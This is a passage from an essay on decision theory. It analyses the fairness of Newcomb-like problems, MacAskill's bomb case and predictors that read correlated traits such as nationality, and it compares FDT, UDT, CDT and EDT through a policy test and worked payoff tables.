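A small difference in accuracy matters less. If the predictor is 99% accurate about simple agents and 98% accurate about complex ones, a simple one-boxer's expected payoff is $10,000 higher than a complex one-boxer's. The problem still fails the policy test, because any such difference is enough to fail it. But every one-boxer can expect at least $959,000 more than any two-boxer, so comparing the two policies remains informative.

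### Agent Simulates Predictor

A complex algorithm may be hard to follow. In Agent Simulates Predictor, a problem credited to Gary Drescher, the agent also has enough computing power to work out what the predictor will do.

The predictor relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, rather than a detailed simulation of her. The agent follows updateless decision theory (UDT) and can simulate him completely, so she works out his forecast before she chooses. She is then certain whether box B is full, whichever choice she supposes she makes, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better and she takes both boxes. The predictor knows enough about UDT to foresee this, so he leaves box B empty and she gets $1,000. If she had been unable to simulate him, she would have taken one box and received $1,000,000.

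This story alone doesn't show that the problem is unfair, because the predictor is right about both the powerful agent and the weaker one, and their policies differ. To run the swap check, we need a powerful agent who takes one box, perhaps after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. If he leaves the box empty whenever he can't follow the agent's reasoning, she gets nothing while a weaker one-boxer gets $1,000,000, so the problem fails the check. But if he could always tell when a powerful agent would one-box, the problem would pass, and the UDT agent would have lost because of her policy.

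A formal version of the problem separates computing power from the strength of each side's axioms. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs about what will happen. In one case, the predictor can search through proofs of any length, but only in ordinary arithmetic. The agent can search only up to a fixed length, but she uses set theory, which can prove that arithmetic is sound. She can therefore prove that his forecast will match her choice, so she takes one box and finds the million. In the other case, their positions are reversed. The agent can check everything the predictor does, but she can't prove that his axioms are sound. She proves that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast is, and she finds box B empty. Her computing power is only part of the trouble, because she also lacks a proof that she can trust the predictor. One could argue that an agent in that position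 is right to take both boxes.

Researchers disagree about whether Agent Simulates Predictor is fair. Vladimir Slepnev says it doesn't seem fair in spirit and fits none of his three classes of fair problems. He leaves open whether someone could define a better class that includes it.

Jessica Taylor thinks a Newcomb-like problem with a fallible predictor looks fair when it is one of a long series. In her version, the agent and the predictor both know the outcome of every earlier problem in the series, perhaps because they now have enough computing power to simulate those problems. The predictor is a program that learns to estimate the answers to calculations it can't yet finish. If the agent follows a consistent policy, the predictor will eventually learn it from her record, whatever her source code, so in the long run her payoffs depend only on her policy.

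Taylor says that asymptotic decision theory, which is designed for agents that learn over many rounds, has a formal notion of fairness that covers the problem. According to *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)*, the original definition required that all agents who select the same action get the same result. The theory also does well in the repeated game, where a more standard learning agent does badly. The standard agent occasionally tries two-boxing at random. The predictor can't foresee these rare trials, so the agent earns an extra $1,000 from them and gradually shifts to two-boxing, until it earns only $1,000 per round. An agent using asymptotic decision theory considers how "always one-box" and "always two-box" would do in its model of the world. If it learns to use the right model, it settles on one-boxing. The definition of fairness is very permissive, though, since it also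 admits problems like the game with Fiona's copy.

Taylor's argument doesn't show that a single round is fair. Before the predictor has learned much, two agents with the same policy can get different amounts because one of them is easier to predict. An agent who cares mostly about the early rounds may never recover what she loses in them. If the earlier rounds really took place, a CDT agent has a causal reason to one-box, so the repeated game is an easier test of CDT than the original problem.

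Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, asks why anyone would want a definition of fairness that excludes Agent Simulates Predictor. He considers a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he thinks this one captures something about bargaining. He describes a game in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human doesn't understand UDT in detail but has heard that it is very good at prediction, so he writes 9. The UDT agent foresees this and writes 1, so it gets $1 and the human gets $9, even though the UDT agent is the better predictor.

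Dai also doubts that the problem is unsolvable. If one theory does well on problems of this kind and another does well on everything else, an agent could first identify the kind of problem she faces and then apply the right theory. His opponent in the discussion suspects that doing well on these problems means doing badly on others. Another difficulty for Dai's proposal is that the procedure for identifying the problem is part of the agent's algorithm and might make her too complex for the predictor to follow.

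Even if Dai is right that a good theory should handle the problem, the policy test may still correctly exclude it from a comparison of winnings. An agent who expects to bargain with weaker predictors has good reason to care how well she will do. But if she loses partly because she is hard to predict, her loss is poor evidence about whether she chose well.

### A bomb in the left box

If a predictor can make mistakes, an agent may find herself looking at the result of one. William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes such a case, in which an agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but if it contains a bomb, she will burn to death. A predictor, long dead, simulated her to predict her choice, and put a bomb in Left if and only if he predicted that she would take Right. He makes only one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions.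 The agent sees a bomb in Left and a note from the predictor saying he expected her to take Right. She is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

CDT and EDT both recommend paying $100 to take Right. FDT recommends Left, because an FDT agent reasons that if her decision function returned "Left", it would also have returned "Left" in the simulation, and there would have been no bomb.

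This argument requires the simulated agent to see a bomb too, which MacAskill doesn't say explicitly. If the simulated agent saw an empty Left box instead, the best policy would be to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left contains a bomb. An FDT agent with that policy would almost always take Left for free, and if the predictor made a mistake, she would pay $100 and live.

Suppose, then, that the simulated agent sees a bomb. Let ε be the predictor's error rate and D the value in dollars that the agent places on her life. If the real agent finds no bomb in Left, she takes it for free. There are two policies to compare:

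- V(take Left on seeing a bomb) = −ε × D
- V(take Right on seeing a bomb) = −(1 − ε) × $100

The problem passes the policy test if the predictor is equally accurate about everyone with the same policy. Someone who takes Left out of habit then has the same tiny chance of burning to death as someone who takes it because she follows FDT. The agent's beliefs are accurate too, so by their own standard FDT's defenders can't dismiss the problem as unfair.

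This problem has the same structure as mechanical blackmail, with $100 in place of the payment and death in place of the published secret. At MacAskill's error rate, Left is the better policy unless the agent values her life at more than about $100 trillion trillion. If the predictor were unreliable enough, FDT would agree with CDT and EDT that she should take Right. For example, if she values her life at $10 million and the predictor errs once in 10,000 predictions, a policy of taking Left costs her $1,000 on average, more than the $100 she would pay for Right.

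MacAskill thinks Left is plainly the wrong choice. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent who is certain what each option will bring should choose the one with the highest payoff. Here, Left brings death and Right costs $100. He answers the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything she sees by saying that on some views an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

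Schwarz has the same reaction to refusing blackmail. In his example, paying $1 would save the victim from ruin, the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and nothing like this will ever happen to the victim again. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are unlikely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replies, "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He thinks it would be insane not to pay, but admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

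*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* gives the usual reply that people who would take Left almost never see a bomb. In all but one of a trillion trillion cases, they keep their lives and their $100. The essay quotes a commenter who says that judging FDT by the remaining case is like calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. We should judge the passengers by what they knew when they boarded.

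But the passengers boarded before they knew the plane would crash, whereas the agent in MacAskill's case sees the bomb before she chooses. As in counterfactual mugging, the argument supports committing beforehand, but she never did.

In a discussion of the essay, another defender questions whether the agent should assume that the situation is real. If her policy is to take Left, she faces a bomb almost exclusively in the predictor's simulation, so her decision helps determine whether the scene she seems to be in ever takes place. A sceptic answers that whatever is happening to her is real by definition. A detailed enough simulation would give her some reason to doubt that she is the real agent. But MacAskill also considers a version in which she is certain what each act would cause, and there she has no such doubt.

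MacAskill also distinguishes a standard for judging acts from a procedure for making decisions. A chess player wins by checkmate, but she plays better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, a disposition to take Left could be the best one for an agent to have, even if taking Left is the wrong act once she can see the bomb. The defender accepts that FDT aims for the most utility over an agent's lifetime, even when it therefore recommends strange acts, and regards this aim as the purpose of a decision theory.

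MacAskill goes too far when he says that FDT does very poorly at achieving utility however we make that criterion precise. Averaged over everything the predictor might do, an agent who would take Left is almost $100 better off than one who would take Right. Among agents who see a bomb, those who take Right lose $100 and those who take Left die. The policy test is based on the first comparison, but that doesn't give an agent who sees the bomb a reason to use the same comparison.

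## Predictors that read a correlated trait

In MacAskill's bomb case, the predictor simulates the agent, so his forecast depends on what she would do. But people can often forecast a decision without modelling it. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* also describes a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. He is a proxy predictor, who bases his forecast only on a trait correlated with the decision. He can have the same record as an ordinary Newcomb predictor, but his problem fails the policy test, and two-boxing is the better choice.

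### Scots and English

Suppose equal numbers of Scots and English people play the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, and 80% of the Scots and 20% of the English take one box. The predictor looks at each player's passport. He puts $1,000,000 in box B for every Scot and nothing in it for anyone English. Four in five one-boxers are Scots, compared with one in five two-boxers, so the average winnings are:

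- One-boxers: 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000
- Two-boxers: 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000

A predictor who read decisions with 80% accuracy would produce exactly the same averages. The two predictors' results differ only when we separate the players by nationality.

| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish player | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| English player | $0 | $1,000 |

Every player gains $1,000 by taking both boxes. The problem also fails the swap check. If we keep a one-boxer's policy the same but make her English instead of Scottish, her payoff falls from $1,000,000 to nothing, so V(one-box) has no single value. (As with the smoking lesion, this assumes that nationality is a fixed trait. If a fair lottery assigned it whatever people's policies were, the problem would pass, with one-boxing worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000.)

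One-boxers in this game are $599,000 richer on average than two-boxers, so they can still ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. But nobody got the million by one-boxing. Higher average winnings therefore can't by themselves justify one-boxing, even in Newcomb's original problem, because the same averages can arise where one-boxing is a mistake.

CDT and FDT recommend two-boxing here, and so does EDT if the agent knows her nationality and how the predictor works. As a commenter on MacAskill's essay points out, an English player who one-boxes has no chance of the million, so her one-boxing is no evidence that she'll get it. Only an EDT agent who doesn't know her nationality would apply the averages to herself and take one box.

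MacAskill thinks that most realistic predictors would work in some such way, and that FDT would therefore recommend two-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. He objects that the intuition for one-boxing, which was supposed to motivate FDT, never seemed to depend on how the predictor made his forecast. In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn accepts that FDT two-boxes against the nationality predictor, but says that what matters is whether two-boxing is correct there, not what originally motivated the theory. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's essay, adds that a problem can be Newcomb-like for EDT but not for FDT, just as transparent Newcomb is Newcomb-like for FDT but not for EDT.

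These replies are right about what the player should do, but anyone who gives them can no longer argue for one-boxing from the predictor's success rate alone.

### What would change the forecast?

A proxy predictor can have the same record as one who reads decisions. To tell them apart, we can ask whether the feature the predictor reads would be different if the agent had a different policy but the same background.

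Yudkowsky raised an early form of this question in his argument about commitments. A CDT agent would pay to bind herself to one-boxing before an ordinary predictor made his forecast, but not before a predictor who based his forecast on her passport.

When the predictor reads nationality, payoffs don't depend only on the agent's policy. A Scot who decides to two-box is still a Scot, so the box stays full. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a reply to MacAskill and other critics of FDT, raises the possibility that an English player might do better by faking a Scottish accent. But if the accent fools the predictor, the predictor is reading accent, not nationality. The player fakes the accent before the predictor fills the box, so a CDT agent would fake it too.

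Payoffs also depend on more than the agent's policy when the predictor relies on her past choices, unless we treat the whole series of rounds as one problem. MacAskill also imagines a predictor who paints the transparent box green because he knows green is the agent's favourite colour and she will struggle to leave the box. She would like green just as much if she had the self-control to leave it, so her taste is a proxy as well.

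A driver who reads a hitchhiker's face can be reading something that depends on his policy or a trait that only correlates with it. If Parfit's driver looks for a blush that appears only when a man doesn't mean to pay, she is reading something that depends on his policy, because he wouldn't blush if he were going to pay. If she instead trusts men with honest-looking jaws, she is reading a proxy. Even the blush is imperfect evidence, since a man who sincerely means to pay but changes his mind at home will look the same as one who does pay, and some men who would refuse blush less than others.

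*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* notes that a man may not be able to look trustworthy at will. His best option may be to concentrate on his gratitude so that he becomes genuinely willing to pay, which changes both his policy and his appearance.

A partial model of the agent reflects some changes of policy but not others. Suppose a predictor models how much a player cares about money but not her superstition about transparent boxes. He will foresee her two-boxing if greed would make her do it, but he will predict wrongly if only the superstition keeps her from two-boxing. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an imperfect model weakens the dependence between forecast and choice, but deny that the dependence disappears.

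We can often answer the question by experiment. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* recommends randomised trials to find out whether a predictor is simulating people or relying on something like a gene. In the Scots and English case, we could choose half of the Scots at random and have them commit to two-boxing before the predictor fills the boxes. They will all find $1,000,000 if he reads passports, but most of them will find nothing if he reads decisions. Simply watching more games wouldn't help, since both kinds of predictor produce the same averages.

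To answer the question, we only need to compare two possible people, such as a Scot who one-boxes and a Scot who two-boxes, so we don't need the impossible suppositions that FDT relies on either. Schwarz wonders why FDT doesn't use a supposition of this kind, such as "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which could easily be true. According to *Contaminated Worlds Theory*, FDT as it stands requires more of an agent than imagining someone who uses a different function. She must imagine that her own function gives a different output and that everyone who predicts it responds accordingly, which is logically impossible.

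Demski suggests that even the nationality predictor's forecast might depend slightly on how the agent reasons. Suppose she two-boxes partly because of a fairy tale that she and 10% of other Scots read as children. If her reasoning had led her to one-box, the other readers might have one-boxed too, and the predictor would then have seen slightly different statistics about Scots. Demski thinks this difference might be too small to affect the forecast. Either way, it bears on what FDT recommends but not on the policy test, which changes one player's policy and leaves the other readers' policies as they are.

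### A predictor who reads both

Many predictors would presumably use both background traits and signs of the decision itself. Suppose that with probability w the predictor reads the player's policy without error, and that otherwise he goes by nationality. The expected payoffs are then:

| | One-box | Two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish player | $1,000,000 | $1,000 + (1 − w) × $1,000,000 |
| English player | w × $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

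For both nationalities, one-boxing gains w × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000. It is therefore the better policy whenever w is above 0.1%.

But the problem still fails the policy test unless w is 1, because a Scot averages (1 − w) × $1,000,000 more than an English player with the same policy. If w is 1%, for example, a Scot gets $1,000,000 by one-boxing and averages $991,000 by two-boxing, while an English player averages $10,000 by one-boxing and gets $1,000 by two-boxing. Everyone gains $9,000 on average by one-boxing, yet a two-boxing Scot averages $981,000 more than a one-boxing English player. We therefore have to compare players of the same nationality to find out which policy is better.

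When w is above 50.05%, every one-boxer has a higher expected payoff than any two-boxer, whatever their nationalities. The problem is still unfair, but which group does better on average no longer depends on what share of each is Scottish.

The predictor's overall accuracy is weak evidence about w. If 80% of Scots and 20% of the English still one-box, a predictor who goes only by nationality is right 80% of the time. A predictor who also reads the policy in 1% of cases is right 80.2% of the time. An observer would need more than 100,000 games to detect that difference with any confidence, but reading the policy in 1% of cases is enough to make one-boxing the better policy.

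### Proxy versions of the other cases

The other problems with predictors also change when the predictor reads only a trait. In the table, the predictor assumes that every Scot would one-box or pay and that no English person would. Death assumes that Scots stay in Damascus and that the English flee to Aleppo. The sums are the same as in the original versions, the risk of termites is 1%, and survival in Death in Damascus is worth $1,000.

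| Problem | Scottish agent | English agent | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent Newcomb | One-box: $1,000,000; two-box: $1,001,000 | One-box: $0; two-box: $1,000 | Two-box |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay: $4,950; refuse: $5,000 | Pay: −$50; refuse: $0 | Refuse |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | Pay: −$1,000; refuse: $0 | −$1,000,000 either way | Refuse |
| XOR blackmail | Pay: −$10,990; refuse: −$10,000 | Pay: −$10,010; refuse: −$10,000 | Refuse |
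| Mechanical blackmail | Pay: −$1,000; refuse: −$1,000,000 | $0 either way | Pay |
| Death in Damascus | Stay: $0; flee: $999 | Stay: $1,000; flee: −$1 | Do what Death doesn't expect |

All six problems now fail the policy test, because agents with the same policy can have different prospects if their nationalities differ.

In transparent Newcomb, the agent gains $1,000 by taking both boxes whether box B is full or empty. The differences between the full-box, empty-box and actual-choice rules also disappear, because the predictor doesn't consider how she would respond. Even a contrarian has a definite payoff. If she is Scottish, she sees the million and takes both boxes, and if she is English, she takes only the empty box.

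In counterfactual mugging with a predictor that goes by nationality, paying costs $100 on tails and doesn't change what happens on heads, so it loses $50 on average. If 80% of Scots and 20% of the English would pay, payers still average $3,950 and refusers $1,000, the same as with a predictor that read policies with 80% accuracy. Payers do better here only because a larger share of them are Scottish.

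In XOR blackmail, refusing remains the better policy, but the problem is now unfair to payers. A Scottish payer gets a letter whenever her house is sound, while an English payer gets one only if she has termites, so the Scot loses $980 more on average. Refusers lose the same amount on average whatever their nationality, because a letter costs them nothing. The predictor can't honestly guarantee that exactly one of his two statements is true, because neither is true if a Scot with a sound house refuses to pay. An EDT agent who knows her nationality and how the predictor uses it learns nothing about the termites from deciding to pay, so she refuses too.

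The right response also changes in mechanical blackmail and in MacAskill's bomb case. The blackmailer targets every Scot, including those who would refuse, so a Scot should pay. If the predictor put the bomb in Left because of the agent's nationality, a policy of taking Left wouldn't have kept it out, and FDT agrees with CDT and EDT that she should pay $100 and live.

In Death in Damascus, if Death predicts from a correlated trait, an agent who knows her type and how Death uses it can escape by going to the city where Death won't be. If she doesn't know her type, let q be the probability that she is the type Death expects to stay. Staying is then worth (1 − q) × $1,000 and fleeing is worth q × $1,000 − $1, so she should flee if q is above 50.05%. The same calculation makes a CDT agent waver in the original problem, but it is sound here because changing her mind doesn't change where Death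 will be.

In all of these cases, the best policy to adopt in advance is also the best thing to do once the situation arises, which is unusual for problems of this kind. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* (2026) discusses the long-running disagreement between academic decision theorists and the online forum where much of the work on FDT and its relatives appeared. It quotes the researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks much of the disagreement is about which questions decision theory should answer. With a proxy predictor, the question of which commitments are worth making and the question of which act is best now have the same answer.

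A proxy predictor's success can also be fragile. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* points out that Scots who realise what the predictor is doing will start to two-box, and he will still fill their boxes. If everyone two-boxed, he would be wrong about every Scot. Similarly, if everyone did the opposite of what their type predicts, Death would always go to the wrong city.

### Is there a line between a regularity and a prediction?

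MacAskill argues that no sharp line separates a mere statistical regularity from a prediction. He imagines a physical condition S, much like the smoking lesion, that both inclines people to one-box and causes money to be in the box. In this case, FDT recommends two-boxing. He then supposes that S has its effect through another agent, who looks at S and fills the box if S will make the person one-box. He expects FDT's defenders to recommend one-boxing here, because someone is now making a prediction. But it seems arbitrary that adding a go-between should matter so much, especially one who barely understands what he is doing.

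Heighn replies that FDT recommends two-boxing in both cases, because a go-between who only looks at S doesn't make the forecast depend on the agent's decision function. The question about changing the agent's policy gives the same result, since S would be the same if she had decided differently.

In MacAskill's second version of the argument, S becomes more complicated in small steps until it resembles a full predictor. At some point a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing, which he finds very implausible. Heighn says this misunderstands FDT, because it doesn't matter how much S resembles an agent. But if S gradually becomes a model of the agent's decision, FDT's recommendation must still change at some point.

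Other defenders accept the switch but deny that it is a problem. Vaniver, a commenter who edited *Cheating Death in Damascus*, compares it to choosing the cheaper of two hotels. If the price of one rises by imperceptible steps, the traveller will at some point switch to the other. Demski adds that CDT's advice can jump in the same way when an agent is unsure what causes what.

Such a jump can be harmless. With the mixed predictor, the advice changes only where the choice makes almost no difference. Two-boxing is better by $1 when w is 0.0999%, and one-boxing is better by $1 when w is 0.1001%.

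This reply works only if dependence comes in degrees. If a system either counted as a model of the agent or didn't, a tiny change to the system could change FDT's valuation of one-boxing by hundreds of thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently think dependence can be weaker or stronger, but they don't explain how to measure it. The policy test avoids this difficulty because w is the proportion of cases in which a different policy would have led to a different forecast.

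*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* argues that the right choice switches more than once as predictors improve. An agent should two-box against the nationality predictor, usually two-box against a human who is a shrewd judge of character, and one-box against a full simulation. If she can tell whether she is in the simulation, she should one-box there and two-box in reality, which earns her $1,001,000.

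The advice about the shrewd human is doubtful when the prizes are $1,000 and $1,000,000, because one-boxing is worthwhile if he notices a change of policy more than once in a thousand times. The last case passes the policy test if the list of observations includes the sign that reveals the simulation, because everyone who responds to that sign in the same way gets the same amount.

The policy test also has a sharp cutoff, because the mixed predictor fails it whenever w is below 1. When w is 99.9999%, a Scottish one-boxer can expect only $1 more than an English one, which would be a silly reason to reject a comparison of theories. A natural solution is to measure how far a problem falls short of passing by the largest difference in expected payoff between agents with the same policy. For the mixed predictor, this difference is (1 − w) × $1,000,000, which falls steadily to zero as w approaches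 1.

### Which algorithm is the predictor running?

MacAskill also argues that there may be no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's algorithm. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign where ours shows a minus. The two machines are computing different things if the foreign sign means what ours does, but they are doing the same calculation in a different notation if its meaning is reversed. He thinks the physical machines don't settle which description is right. In the same way, whether an FDT agent should one-box or two-box depends on how we interpret the predictor's simulation.

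He also worries that, with a loose enough interpretation, one could find the agent's algorithm almost anywhere. If part of the US economy happened to match it, imagining a different decision would mean imagining a different economy too.

The 2026 essay *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* extends the objection to algorithms that are similar but not identical, since a predictor is unlikely to run an exact copy of the agent. It argues that there is no fact about what the predictor's algorithm would have returned if the agent's had returned something else, which is impossible. If FDT instead relied on what the agent would learn about the world from her algorithm's output, it would recommend one-boxing against a predictor who only checks for a gene. Counting only what she would learn about other algorithms doesn't solve the problem, because if an algorithm checks for a lesion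 and harms the people who have it, refraining from smoking is good news about that algorithm's output.

Heighn replies that the calculators run different algorithms but both depend on the same function, since the foreign one does the same sum and then changes the sign. A commenter on MacAskill's essay similarly argues that if the simulation outputs "une boîte" when the agent outputs "one box", we can just translate between them.

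*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* turns this idea into a procedure. The agent first works out what CDT recommends. She then looks for a process in the world that matches her own decision-making once its inputs and outputs are relabelled. If she finds one, she works out which policy would be best if the process changed along with her, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. She departs from CDT only if that policy gives a better result. She would one-box against a simulator but not against someone who reads a gene, because she would never see the gene change with her decision. Nobody has proposed a match with the economy that an agent could use.

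This deals with the calculators, but it also changes the theory by making the right choice depend on which matches an agent can find and test. Two agents facing the same predictor could then rightly choose differently, which the essay accepts. Demski concedes that explaining what would follow from a different output is a serious problem for FDT, though he thinks rival theories face it too.

The objection applies much less to the policy test, because we don't have to decide which algorithm the predictor is running. We need to know what the agent does with the boxes and how much money she finds in them. Neither depends on whether the predictor's notes are in English, French or reversed arithmetic. The swap check does change the agent's algorithm, but only to see whether anything besides her policy affects her payoff, so we don't need an exact account of when two algorithms are the same.

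Commenters on *functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong* discuss a predictor who simulates the agent, but whose simulation goes wrong in exactly those cases where her choice doesn't match her gene. He therefore always makes the forecast he would have made by looking at the gene. The commenters argue that FDT recommends two-boxing here, even though the predictor runs a simulation. The problem fails the policy test, as it would if he read the gene directly, because carriers and non-carriers with the same policy find different sums in the box.

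The boundary between an agent's background and her policy is somewhat vague. A predictor who scans her brain might be reading a general tendency that she could overcome or the very state that will make her take one box. Holding the scanned state fixed while changing her policy makes sense in the first case but perhaps not in the second.

The difficulty is greatest when a gene completely determines the choice. Two people with the same policy would then either both have the gene or both lack it, so the problem passes the test if we consider only people who could actually exist. It fails if we also consider a carrier who somehow chose differently, since the predictor would treat her like any other carrier.

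Demski thinks that nobody should pose a decision problem without a well-specified way of putting agents into it. For the nationality predictor, that means saying whether a Scot can be a two-boxer and what he would find in his box.
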